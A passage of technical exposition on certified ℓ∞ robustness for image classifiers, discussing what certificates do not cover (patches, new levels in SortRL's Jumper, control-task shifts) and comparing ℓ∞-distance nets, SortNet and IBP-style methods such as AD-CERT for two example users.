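Even ordinary noise can push an image outside the certified box. If random noise with a standard deviation of 2.2 brightness levels affects all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, more often than not at least one value will move by more than eight levels. The prediction will probably stay the same, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

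No ℓ∞ certificate can protect against a sticker or patch that may turn black pixels white. This would require a radius of 1, and a classifier cannot certify even a radius of 0.5 for two images that it puts in different classes. Both images are within 0.5 of the uniform grey image whose pixels all equal 0.5, and the classifier gives that grey image only one class. Protection against patches needs a threat model that limits how many pixels change instead of how much each one changes.

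The certificate also applies to one image at a time and does not help the network with new kinds of images. In the game Jumper, SortRL's average score on the levels used for training was 9.10, even under pixel attacks at 40/255. On new levels, it scored about half that, between 4.6 and 4.7, with or without attacks.

For control tasks, Nie and colleagues list further problems that robustness to observations does not solve. The environment may respond differently from the one used in training. For example, a robot arm that reads its sensors correctly can still drop an object that is heavier than expected. Something may also disturb the actions, or the rewards used for training may be wrong.

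### Two worked choices

The plain ℓ∞-distance net with the combined loss is the best starting point for a user who classifies small images at a radius of 8/255 and needs a certificate immediately for each one. Its certified accuracy is practically the same as SortNet's, but it certifies an image in 0.17 milliseconds instead of 0.8 and trains in 6.8 hours instead of 11.7. The shorter schedule of 800 epochs cuts training to about 4.2 hours with little loss of accuracy. SortNet becomes worth the extra training and certification time at smaller radii.

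This user also needs a plan for the many images that won't get a certificate, which could be sent to a person or a slower system. Wrong predictions can have certificates too, so the user should measure on labelled images how often certified predictions are correct.

The other user works at 2/255 and cares most about accuracy on unperturbed images. An IBP-style method is the clear choice, because AD-CERT has more than 11 points higher clean accuracy than SortNet with a conventional head and certifies more images. The user has to train a teacher and wait for a verifier, which is reasonable if the certificates are for a single evaluation before release.

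If the same user later needs a certificate for every incoming image, the choice is less obvious. SortNet with a head is then the best option at 2/255 among the networks that Zhang and colleagues timed. Its median certified accuracy is 3.6 points above that of the IBP network of Shi and colleagues, and both take less than a millisecond per image. Before giving up so much clean accuracy, the user should check how many images the AD-CERT network can certify with interval bounds alone. The number may be low, since AD-CERT puts little weight on the IBP loss at this radius, but the test takes only seconds.
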